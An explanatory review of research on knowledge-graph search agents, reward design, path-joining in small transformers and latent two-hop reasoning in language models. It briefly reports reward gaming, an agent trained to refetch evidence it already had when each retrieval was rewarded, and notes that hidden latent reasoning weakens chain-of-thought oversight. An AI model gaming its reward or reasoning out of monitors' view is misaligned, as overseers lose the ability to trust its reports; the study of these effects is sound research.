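Training begins with imitation of a teacher model with 235 billion parameters. Each training question comes with a formal query whose conditions spell out a path to the answer. The teacher receives this query and calls Search to follow the path. A program discards any attempt that ends in a wrong answer or includes a failed call, and the small model learns to reproduce the rest. The small model never sees the formal query, so it has to learn to find a path from the question.

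Reinforcement learning follows, on the same questions. The model attempts each question eight times, and the software compares every attempt's reward rᵢ with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive Aᵢ become more likely. If all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, which is one reason to start with imitation. The reward for an attempt with n calls is

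r = g · m · f(n), where f(n) = max(0.3, 1 − 0.05 · max(0, n − T)).

The factor g is 1 if the agent called Search at least once and gave its answer in the right format, and m is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference. Both are otherwise 0. The threshold T is set so that three quarters of the teacher's attempts needed at most T turns. With T = 6, a correct answer after nine calls earns 0.85. A wrong answer always earns 0, so the agent can't gain by giving up early.

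Sun, Hao and colleagues tested each stage on WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA, a third dataset built on Freebase. The scores are percentages of exact matches.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, best of three prompting methods | 62.2 | 42.0 | 28.8 |
| Search tool, no training | 50.9 | 35.3 | 55.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 80.9 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
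| Imitation only | 89.6 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

Without training, access to the graph made the model worse on WebQSP and CWQ. Most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning then added one to three points. The paper's text gives slightly different scores for the partial versions, which would put reinforcement learning's gain on WebQSP at only 0.8 points. Reinforcement learning helped more when there were fewer training examples. With 2,700 CWQ questions instead of 8,700, it raised the score by 7.8 points, from 79.1 to 86.9. Reinforcement learning also reduced the average number of calls used to reach a correct answer, from 2.68 to 2.28 on WebQSP and from 4.98 to 4.80 on CWQ.

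Search-on-Graph-R1's CWQ score is the highest in the paper's comparison. The best system using GPT-4 without further training reached 82.2, and ChatKBQA, a trained model that writes a formal query in one step, reached 86.0. Explore-on-Graph, which also trains Llama 3.1 but puts a previously extracted part of the graph in the prompt, scored higher on WebQSP (92.8) and lower on CWQ (82.6). Because Search-on-Graph-R1 queries all of Freebase, gaps in the commonly reused CWQ extracts don't limit its score.

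The tests give the agent the correct starting entities, so they don't measure whether it can find them itself. They also use the faulty CWQ labels, so exact matching sometimes rewards the agent for reproducing an error.

### Right answers without evidence

The reward also doesn't depend on what the calls to Search return, so an agent could look up one fact, answer from memory and still earn the full reward. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three levels of success. An answer is correct if it matches the reference, reached if it appears among the entities that the agent's queries returned, and supported if the returned triples are enough to derive it.

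One of their questions asks for an airline that operates the Embraer 195 and has its base at an airport that bears the name of Margaret Kenyatta's father. Four triples lead to the answer:

```
Margaret Kenyatta → father → Jomo Kenyatta
Jomo Kenyatta International Airport → named after → Jomo Kenyatta
Kenya Airways → airline hub → Jomo Kenyatta International Airport
Kenya Airways → item operated → Embraer 195
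```

Three agents gave the correct answer, Kenya Airways. Think-on-Graph retrieved only the first triple and never found the airline in the graph, so its answer was correct but not reached. Plan-on-Graph started at the aircraft, found the airline through the fourth triple and stopped. Its answer was reached but not supported, because it retrieved nothing that connected the airline to the airport. The agent trained with the new method, FoG, made nine queries and retrieved all four triples.

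To score evidence, Sun, Zhao and colleagues compare the set T of triples that the agent retrieved with the set S* of triples known to support the answer:

coverage = |T ∩ S*| / |S*|.

Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph each covered a quarter of the chain above. The training reward adds coverage to the usual terms:

R = 0.7 · F1 + 0.3 · reached + 0.5 · valid + coverage,

where "valid" is the share of turns that follow the required format and run without error. If all its calls were valid, Plan-on-Graph's walk would earn 1.75 and the complete one 2.5. Without the coverage term, both would earn 1.5 and training would have no reason to prefer the complete walk.

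The software credits each triple to the turn that first retrieves it. When it instead credited every retrieval, the agent learned to fetch evidence it already had. The share of queries that did this rose from 8.6 to 29.4 percent, and coverage fell from 58.6 to 52.2 percent.

This reward requires training questions with known evidence, which is hard to find after the question is written. Sun, Zhao and colleagues instead build each question backwards from its answer. A teacher model takes an answer from Wikidata and writes a one-hop question about it. The model then replaces an entity named in the question with a description that takes another fact to resolve. For example, "Jomo Kenyatta" could become "Margaret Kenyatta's father". The software keeps the triples used at each stage, so the finished question comes with its evidence. From 20,000 starting entities, the process produced 6,588 questions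 that passed all the checks.

The results below are for GTSQA, a set of Wikidata questions with supporting triples. KG-R1 is an earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning. Here it uses the same 4-billion-parameter model as FoG.

| Agent | Correct (%) | Reached (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 39.3 | 35.7 | 25.4 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 42.4 | 51.0 | 37.3 |
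| KG-R1 | 47.7 | 61.4 | 54.1 |
| FoG, imitation only | 46.2 | 58.5 | 49.9 |
| FoG, no reward for evidence | 47.0 | 61.0 | 51.4 |
| FoG, full reward | 50.5 | 65.3 | 58.6 |

Rewarding answers and valid calls raised coverage by only 1.5 points over imitation. Adding the evidence term raised it another 7.2 points and also improved the answers. Plan-on-Graph answered more questions correctly than it retrieved answers for, so at least 9 percent of its correct answers had no support in what it retrieved. The table doesn't show how many correct answers had full support, because it averages coverage over right and wrong answers. Even the fully trained agent missed about 41 percent of the evidence, and retrieving a triple doesn't prove that the model used it.

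A language model can judge the evidence instead. In *RANGER*, Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking who Srinivasa Ramanujan's academic advisor was. A path through the Hardy–Ramanujan formula reaches the right answer, G. H. Hardy, but doesn't show that he advised Ramanujan. In their method, a judge model gives a walk 1 point if its triples imply the fact, 0.5 if they are only relevant and 0 otherwise. On 150 questions, this reward led to an answer score of 0.697, against 0.677 for a reward based mainly on reaching the answer. The difference amounts to three questions, too few to show which reward is better. A smaller judge model gave the highest scores and produced a worse agent. When Sun, Zhao and colleagues replaced their evidence term with a judge model, coverage on GTSQA was 53.4 percent, 5.3 points below their full method.

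The agent also kept some of its skill on an unfamiliar graph. After training on Wikidata alone, it answered 77.2 percent of WebQSP questions correctly on Freebase, compared with 71.6 percent after imitation only.

### Tools compared with a graph in the prompt

If a graph is small enough to fit in the prompt, researchers can test whether a model does better by exploring it step by step than by reading it all at once. Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026) made this comparison in *GraphWalk*, without any training. (GraphWalks, a benchmark, is a different work.) They generated random graphs in which every label is a meaningless string of four to eight characters, so a model can't answer from memory. The model can use four tools, which find a node by one of its properties, list a node's neighbours, list the values that a property takes, and record the model's notes.

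Each model answered 120 questions of 12 types, such as counting nodes, finding paths, and finding nodes that have one kind of connection but not another. These are the percentages of fully correct answers for two models from 2025. The second, o4-mini, is a reasoning model.

| Nodes in the graph | GPT-4.1 with tools | GPT-4.1, graph in prompt | o4-mini, graph in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.2 | 17.5 | 49.2 |
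| 150 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| 500 | 26.7 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

Accuracy with tools hardly changed as the graph grew, because each call returns only a small part of it. With the whole graph in the prompt, o4-mini went from the best result to the worst, although the largest graph still fitted in its context window. Ghandi and colleagues didn't run the reasoning models with tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether tools would have prevented that decline.

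The advantage of tools at 100 nodes is also less clear than the accuracy suggests. Ghandi and colleagues write that tools improved F1, but in their own figures GPT-4.1's F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.43 with tools, so tools led to more fully correct answers but fewer partly correct ones. In some failures, the model had gathered the right evidence but didn't write its answer in the required format.

In a second experiment, the models had to solve ten mazes of 10 by 10 cells. GPT-4.1 solved all ten with tools and one without, while o4-mini solved all ten without tools. However, the tools marked visited cells, gave each cell's straight-line distance to the goal and assembled the final path from the cells visited. Remembering visited nodes is one of the main demands of depth-first search, so GPT-4.1's result with tools is weaker evidence of its own ability to search.

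### Moving between Wikipedia pages

A model can't draw on memory when a graph's labels are meaningless. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a graph that models know a lot about. Its nodes are 549,232 Wikipedia pages and its edges are the links between them. The model has to get from one page to another, such as from "Banana" to "Ferrari", in at most 30 steps. At each step it sees the titles of the current page, the target and the pages already visited, along with up to 50 links. It can see another page's links only by going there, which uses up a step, so it can't run a breadth-first search and has to guess from memory where each link might lead.

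The shortest path is three or four steps in the easy games, five or six in the medium ones and seven or eight in the hard ones. The table gives the percentage of games each model completed.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
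| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 84.5 | 39.3 | 7.0 |

The rules help the models somewhat, because when a page has more than 50 links, the software keeps those closest to the target. When it instead kept one best link and a random selection of others, Gemini 2.5 Flash's win rate on medium games fell from 53.0 to 33.3 percent, though most models changed little. On a set of easier games from a public website, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 won every time and took shorter routes than human players, who won 98.5 percent of the time.

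Knowledge of Wikipedia explains only part of the differences between models. Ziomek and colleagues asked the models whether particular pages link to each other. Among models without reasoning training, those that did better on this test usually won more games. Reasoning models had win rates up to 20 percentage points higher than other models with similar knowledge. They usually began sensibly, by heading for a broad page with many links.

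The models struggled most after a wrong turn. Ziomek and colleagues count a loop whenever a model revisits a page. Gemini 3 looped in 13 percent of easy games and still won 62 percent of those. It looped in 86 percent of hard games and won only 10 percent of those, but it won every hard game without a loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92 percent of hard games and won 12 percent of those. (The main text gives 1 percent, which doesn't fit the model's overall score.) These figures alone don't prove that loops cause failure, because a model that has lost its way plays for longer and has more chances to revisit a page.

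The records of individual games give more direct evidence. In one hard game, Gemini 3 had to find the page for Rojhuwas, an Indian village, and reached the page for the right district by step 8. It then spent most of the remaining steps going back and forth between the pages for Rewari and Bawal, expecting one of them to list the village. The prompt lists the pages already visited, the same record that keeps a depth-first search from going in circles. In nearly all the looping games that Ziomek and colleagues read, the model mentioned the repetition in its reasoning, but it often still returned to the same pages until its steps ran out. In another game, Gemini 3 repeatedly went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" before it noted the loop at step 26, chose "Ephesus" instead and won.

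Ziomek and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Its success rate rose from 22.5 to 67.5 percent on easy games, but only from 1.3 to 4.6 percent on medium games, and it stayed at zero on hard ones. Part of the gain on easy games may come from learning to follow the instructions, since an instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 scored 49.0 percent elsewhere in the paper. The reward depended only on whether the model chose the link on the starting page that was closest to the target, so the model never practised what to do after a wrong turn.

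## Learning to join paths seen separately in training

The agents described so far can look up an edge whenever they need one. A model without tools must rely on what it learned in training, and few documents contain every step of a long inference. One proposal is that training text resembles many short walks on a hidden graph, whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are the connections writers make between them. If the model can join walks that share a node, it can get from a question to its answer even when no single walk connects them. Researchers have tested this mostly with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data, so that they know exactly which paths the training data contained.

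### Concepts that never appear together

A chain of thought can improve an answer even though it adds no new information about the world. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) explain this by the locality of experience: people and texts mostly deal with a few closely related things at a time. A Wikipedia page about France names its capital, and the page about Paris describes the city's climate, but the page about France usually doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model asked about the capital's climate can first write that the capital is Paris, and then use two connections that are common in its training text.

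The same argument works for probabilities. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A).

For example, let A be whether it is the rainy season, B whether it rains today and C whether the road is slippery. Rain falls on 90 percent of days in the rainy season and on 20 percent of other days. The road is slippery on 80 percent of days with rain and 10 percent of days without. A learner has seen the season together with the rain, and the rain together with the road, but never the season together with the road. It can still work out the probability of a slippery road in the rainy season:

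0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A learner that answers directly has no examples to go by. It might give each outcome a probability of 0.5, or use the overall probability that the road is slippery, which is 0.36 if the rainy season lasts three months.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that the stepwise estimate is better than the direct one for any chain of variables if training shows only neighbouring pairs. In their proof, the training objective also moves every estimate part of the way towards equal probabilities. For two variables that never occur together, there is no data to counter this, so the direct estimate is 0.5. For neighbours, the learner's estimate is a mixture of the true probabilities and equal probabilities. If the mixture is 90 percent truth, the learner estimates 0.9 as 0.86, 0.8 as 0.77 and 0.1 as 0.14, which gives a stepwise estimate of 0.68. This is 0.05 from the true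 value, while the direct estimate is 0.23 from it. Each further link brings the stepwise estimate closer to equal probabilities, so its advantage shrinks as the chain grows.

Prystawski and colleagues then trained transformers on networks of 100 variables. Each training example showed one variable and some of those near it, and certain pairs never appeared together. In the test, the model either gave the probability of the target variable at once or first wrote out other variables that it selected itself. Writing them out made the estimates more accurate, but only when the groups in the training examples matched the real dependencies. When the examples showed nearly all the variables at once, the extra steps did not help substantially. When the groups came from a different network, variables that appeared together seldom influenced each other, so the model had no reliable steps to chain.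 Its estimates then stayed close to each variable's overall frequency rather than to equal probabilities, as in the proof. The paper does not explain this difference.

Local examples also made training more efficient. A model that wrote out intermediate steps closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even though its examples included the tested pairs. Prystawski and colleagues chose networks and test pairs in which the variables strongly influenced each other, so these results apply to strong dependencies. With weak dependencies, a variable's overall frequency would have been nearly the right answer.

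### Adding up the evidence from many paths

A knowledge graph often has several paths between two entities, and some are better evidence than others. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, propose that a language model in effect adds up the paths it saw in training, much as the Path Ranking Algorithm does. For an entity e₁ and a relation r, a candidate answer e₂ gets the score

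S(e₂ | e₁, r) = Σ_h w_r(h) · P(e₂ | e₁, h).

As in that algorithm, P(e₂ | e₁, h) is the probability that a random walker at e₁ follows the relation path h to e₂, and w_r(h) is the weight of h as evidence for r. Suppose a graph doesn't include where Portugal is located. Portugal's only edge leads to its neighbour Spain, and Spain has four edges, including "located in" Southern Europe. The walker follows "neighbour of" and then "located in" with probability 1 × ¼. If that relation path has a high weight, Southern Europe gets a high score.

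To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained small models on random walks over knowledge graphs and asked them for missing facts. Every entity and relation was a meaningless token. They compared the models' answer probabilities with the formula's weighted sum on a graph about countries, which had two relations, and a graph about medicine, which had 49. On both, the probabilities were closer to the weighted sum than to a sum that counts all relation paths equally. On the medical graph, the model was also more accurate than the weighted sum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model adjusts the weights to the starting entity, which the formula doesn't allow. They call their account one of many valid explanations. The comparison covers only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show whether they compute anything like this sum internally.

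The length of the training walks affected accuracy on all five graphs. Models trained on isolated triples did much worse than models trained on walks of up to five steps. Accuracy usually peaked at some length and then fell slightly as walks got longer, probably because a long walk puts unrelated facts side by side.

The same team also built walks from worked solutions to mathematics and logic problems. Their software turned each step of a solution into a vector and grouped similar vectors into 100 clusters, which served as nodes. A walk copied a few steps from one solution, then continued with steps from another solution that had a step in the same cluster. Four models trained on such walks for 500 updates and on the original solutions for 2,000. They did better on all five datasets than the same models trained only on the solutions for 2,500 updates, with average gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points.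 For example, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 41.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when trained with the walks and 37.1 percent without them.

These gains depended heavily on the settings. On the three mathematics datasets, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 averaged 36.7 percent without training on walks and 39.6 percent with it. Training on walks for 1,000 updates instead of 500 lowered the average to 36.3 percent, and using 200 clusters instead of 100 lowered it to 36.7 percent. The mathematics results therefore support the proposal less strongly than the knowledge graph results do.

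### Stitching paths together on a fixed graph

The main experiments in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* use a single graph without relation labels or cycles. A two-layer transformer trains on paths from this graph and then has to tell whether one node is reachable from another. A version that writes out a path before answering is more accurate than one that answers directly, especially when training contains only short paths and the test requires longer ones. The path-writing version produces new paths by joining parts of different training paths.

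A one-layer version of the model attended mainly to the goal and the current node when choosing the next node, so the researchers tried to reproduce its choices with a simple rule. The rule adds a vector for the goal to a vector for the current node, then picks the node whose vector has the largest inner product with the sum. It succeeded on 99.8 percent of 500 new pairs, compared with 99.6 percent for the model, and more than three quarters of its paths were identical to the model's. Nodes near the goal tended to have vectors that matched the goal's vector well, so the model had learned a rough measure of distance.

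This measure also explains why the model's paths were shorter on average than the real paths between the same nodes, since nodes closer to the goal scored higher. A shorter path on a graph is just as correct if all its edges exist, but in written reasoning a preference for short paths could lead a model to leave out steps that a reader needs.

The model made two kinds of errors. It could write an edge that doesn't exist, called a misstep, or end somewhere other than the goal, called a planning failure. It learned to avoid missteps first, and planning failures began to decline only after about 200 updates. In another experiment, the prompt contained example paths showing how several smaller graphs connect. The model could follow these connections in orders it had never seen, but it failed when the chain of graphs was longer than any in its training data.

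### Adjacency and observed reachability

Success on new pairs of nodes can overstate how well a model joins paths, because a single training path may already contain nearly the whole route between the two nodes. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines what a transformer learns from a set of paths in one fixed graph. Each training example gives a start, a goal and a path between them.

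An ideal solver needs two tables. The adjacency table A has A(i, k) = 1 if an edge leads from node i to node k. The reachability table R has R(t, k) = 1 if the goal t is reachable from k. At node i, the solver picks any k for which both entries are 1, and repeats this until it arrives. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can store both tables if its vectors are large enough. In a simplified version of this transformer, the probability of choosing k next is proportional to

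exp(W^M(i, k) + W^V(t, k)),

where the weights W^M correspond to adjacency and W^V to reachability. As in the rule from the stitching experiment, one term depends on the current node and the other on the goal.

Next-token training, in which the model learns to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, doesn't fill in the whole of R. It raises W^V(t, k) only if k appears after the starting node on some training path to t. Suppose the training data consist of two paths:

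```
1 → 2 → 3
3 → 4 → 5
```

The test asks for a path from 1 to 5. A person would reason that 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, so 5 is reachable from 1. The model, at node 1, has the following information about its next step:

| Candidate | Edge from 1 in the training data | Seen on a training path to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes |

No candidate has both properties, so the right choice, node 2, has no clear advantage over two impossible ones. If the model reached node 3, the edge and the goal would both favour node 4.

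The training objective itself discourages the missing inference. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data,

P(next = k | current = i, goal = t) = N(i, t, k) / N(i, t),

where N(i, t, k) counts how often k follows i on a path to t, and N(i, t) counts all the steps from i on such paths. A model that raised the probability of a next node never seen with that goal would move away from these frequencies and increase its loss.

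Experiments on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes agree with this analysis. In trained models, the weights for real but unobserved reachability were almost the same as those for nodes with no path to the goal. Accuracy was usually much lower when no neighbour of the start had appeared after the first node in any training path to the goal. Enlarging the transformer to six layers and six heads didn't remove the difficulty.

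Unlike these models, those of Prystawski and colleagues did connect variables seen separately, but a wrong step mattered less in their task. Their models could write variables until they reached the target, and long detours did little harm. In the path task, one edge that doesn't exist makes the whole answer wrong.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can change this because the model generates paths that are not in the original data. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) continues the ALPINE project with a one-layer transformer and a graph of 100 nodes. It uses about 20 percent of the reachable node pairs for training and the rest for testing.

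Policy gradient is the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning for language models. When the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one, each update is provably equivalent to supervised training on the model's own correct paths. Policy gradient's advantage over supervised training on a fixed set of paths comes from exploration, which keeps adding new correct paths to the data. In the experiment, further supervised training on the original paths lowered accuracy on the test pairs, while policy gradient raised it.

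Policy gradient also reduced the variety of the model's answers, and kept doing so after the model reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs. Eventually the model produced only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on the test pairs fell. A common remedy, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, preserved variety but limited both accuracy on the training pairs and improvement on the test pairs.

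Wang and colleagues then tried Q-learning, a method common in game playing, which estimates the value of each move from the best move available afterwards:

Q(t, i, k) = reward + max_m Q(t, k, m).

In this version, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for using an edge that doesn't exist. In the two-path example, with 5 as the goal, the step from 4 to 5 has a value of 1. The step from 3 to 4 gets no reward, but its value is also 1 because it leads to a step with that value. By the same reasoning, the steps from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2 also have a value of 1. The model can thus learn to go from 1 to 2 on the way to 5, the inference that next-token training missed. In general, the values approach A(i, k) + R(t, k) − 1 for the true tables, and all correct next steps end up with the same value, which preserves variety. Accuracy on the test pairs was significantly higher than with policy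 gradient.

The proof requires the model to keep trying every combination of goal, current node and next node, which would be impossible on a very large graph. The reward also requires a checker that knows which edges exist. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete correct paths, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* proves that supervised training on shortest paths, which contain no wrong turns, also fails to teach a model to backtrack efficiently.

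### Reused and shortened paths

A model that joins paths can also produce connections that don't exist. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some hallucinations (fluent but unsupported statements) to two faults that appear at different stages of training.

They call the first fault path reuse. Their model trained on a graph of ten nodes. Each prompt listed some of the graph's edges and asked for a route that used only those. Early in training, the model often used edges from the full graph that the prompt hadn't listed. In a real conversation, this would mean answering from memory and ignoring what the user just said. The model eventually learned to search the listed edges when it trained on 20 percent of about four million training examples. Longer training didn't solve the problem when it had only 0.1 percent of them, although the loss kept falling.

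The second fault, path compression, appears late in training when the model has to recall edges from memory. The model turns a chain from David to John to Kim into a direct link from David to Kim. Dai and colleagues trained models on graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into communities, with many edges within communities and few between them. Accuracy rose close to perfect, then declined. With 10 densely connected communities it fell only from 1.0 to 0.98, but with 50 communities it fell from 0.97 to 0.85. In a closer analysis of one graph, the most common error was a jump to a node three hops away. The models tended to skip nodes with few outgoing edges, particularly those that linked two communities.

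Dai and colleagues suggest that the models confuse appearing on the same path with being connected by an edge. Two nodes that are often three hops apart in the training paths become strongly associated, and this association can outweigh the rarer link to a node between them. Path compression adds false edges, so it is more serious than the bias towards short paths in the stitching experiment. Extra layers didn't prevent it. However, each training step in these results covered the whole dataset seven times, so the decline may matter less for models that see most of their text only once or a few times.

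The effect also appeared in ordinary sentences. Dai and colleagues had a Gemini model turn paths through a network of 500 people into stories of about 80 words, then trained new transformers on these stories. The transformers' own stories left out the fewest intermediate people early in training and more later, even though the loss remained low. In a separate test on artificial graphs, reinforcement learning that rewarded real edges raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by up to about 20 points, but made some heavily affected models worse.

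### Training on short paths to answer longer questions

If models can join short paths, then training them on simple questions about single facts from a knowledge graph can prepare them for longer chains. *Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026) tries this with two medical graphs of about 6,000 triples each, one about diabetes and the other about gastroparesis, a condition in which the stomach empties too slowly.

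Fonseka and Jha fine-tune Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions about patients, one for each triple. A language model writes each question with an explanation. In one version, it receives only the triple, while in the other it also receives related triples from the same passage. For example, along with the triple stating that vomiting is a finding associated with delayed gastric emptying, it receives triples stating that diabetes can cause gastroparesis and that nausea is a symptom of gastroparesis.

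They then test the model on a second question about every triple and repair what it got wrong. A judge model classifies each error as the result of a false triple, a bad question or a real gap in knowledge. Only the gaps lead to new training questions, with more questions for facts that the model repeatedly fails to learn than for new errors. The cycle continues until the model answers every remaining question correctly. The score is perfect partly because they remove triples that the model still fails after three rounds of repair and a second judge's review.

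The model is then trained with reinforcement learning on about 5,500 questions. Roughly a quarter of them need one hop and the rest need two. In early trials that used only two-hop questions, the model began to forget single facts. The reward is 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer can receive a higher reward if the model's written reasoning mentions the concepts on the path.

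The final tests use questions that need three, four or five hops, more than any question in training. For both diseases, the strongest models had trained with the related triples, then gone through repair and reinforcement learning, in that order. Reinforcement learning brought larger and steadier gains when it started from a repaired model. This fits the view that a model can join facts reliably only if it knows each of them, but the repaired models also had extra practice questions, which may account for part of the gain.

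These questions test the joining of paths less strictly than artificial graphs do. One sample question describes a patient with long-standing diabetes, nausea and no blockage of the stomach, and asks which finding would best establish the diagnosis. Qwen3-14B was trained on a great deal of medical text, so it might produce the answer, delayed stomach emptying on a scan, without following the path used to write the question.

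## Combining remembered facts without written steps

A large pretrained model could answer the question about Stevie Wonder's mother by following two edges of its memorized graph in one forward pass, first identifying the singer of "Superstition" and then recalling his mother. It could also produce her name without identifying the singer, perhaps because some article in its training text mentions both the song and the mother. Yang and colleagues explain that the difference matters for correcting a model, because if it stores the answers to two-hop questions separately, changing one fact won't change the answers that depend on it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) adds that the difference matters for safety, because reading an AI system's chain of thought is a less reliable way to oversee it if the system can do the same reasoning without writing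 it down.

### Ruling out shortcuts

The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country where a park lies. The gap fell from 72 percent for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39 percent for one with 405 billion, but it did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion. Reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o.

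Correct answers are harder to interpret than failures because a model can produce them without combining the two facts. For *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested models on two shortened versions of each one. If a model completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", it may just be naming a famous spouse. If it gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it has linked the song directly to her. The researchers dropped a prompt if the model answered either shortened version correctly, which left more than 70,000 prompts for each model.

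Such filters can't detect when a model has memorized the whole two-hop fact from a sentence in its training text. Searching a pretraining corpus for these sentences is very difficult, and Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that memorized answers explain much, though not all, of models' success on two-hop questions. Researchers have therefore looked for the bridge entity inside the model and tested models on invented facts that appear in no earlier text.

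### Finding the bridge entity inside the model

Yang and colleagues searched Llama 2 models for the bridge entity on 45,595 two-hop prompts. They took the vector x⁽ˡ⁾ that layer *l* produces at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into token probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. Their recall score is the logarithm of the probability of the first token in the singer's name:

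recall⁽ˡ⁾ = log softmax(norm(x⁽ˡ⁾) · W), read at the entry for "Stevie".

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the model's matrix for turning vectors into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They then changed the song to "Thriller", which has a different singer. A model that identifies the singer should give "Stevie" a higher score with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". At the best layer, the score was higher with "Superstition" for 71 percent of prompts in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, compared with 50 percent by chance.

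To test the second hop, the researchers altered the vector slightly in the direction that raises the recall score. They then checked whether the model's prediction for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It moved closer for 64 percent of prompts in the smallest model and 61 percent in the largest, so a larger model was better at the first hop but not at the second. Results were much stronger for some kinds of question than for others. In the largest model, more than 64 percent of prompts passed both tests for 12 of the 52 kinds, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The paper's summary gives this threshold as 80 percent, the rate each hop would need separately (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). These figures count how often a score moved in the expected direction, however slightly, so they show that the bridge entity has some influence but not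 that it decides the answer.

Biran and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes, which has the model describe one of its own vectors. A separate prompt contains examples such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder. The researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the one they want to examine, and the model continues the text. If the vector came from the word "Imagine" and the model describes John Lennon, the vector contained the bridge entity.

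When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the song title (or its equivalent) in 46 to 75 percent of cases, mostly in early layers. The answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. In a Llama 2 model with 40 layers, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17. Between these stages, mainly in the middle layers, attention carried information from the title to the last word.

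This order suggests how a model can store both facts and still fail. Suppose it identifies Lennon at layer 20, but the fact about his wife is stored at layer 10. The forward pass has already gone past layer 10 by then. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average when the model failed, though in one of those four the difference was only 0.2 layers.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the model use its early layers again. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, then let the forward pass continue. For 32 to 66 percent of failed prompts, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model offers 496 such choices, so some of these successes may be luck. The method isn't practical, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. A written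 chain of thought also lets the model use its early layers again, and it doesn't require anyone to choose layers.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Changing the bridge entity and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this for one example, in which the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They approximated part of the model with 30 million features, components that often respond to a single recognizable concept. They drew a computation graph with the active features as nodes and their effects on one another as edges. In this graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

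Because the graph describes an approximation of the model, the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so the change in the answer must have come from the intermediate step.

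The model used a shortcut to Austin alongside the two-step route, so a single answer can draw on both. Lindsey and colleagues present the example as proof that the mechanism exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

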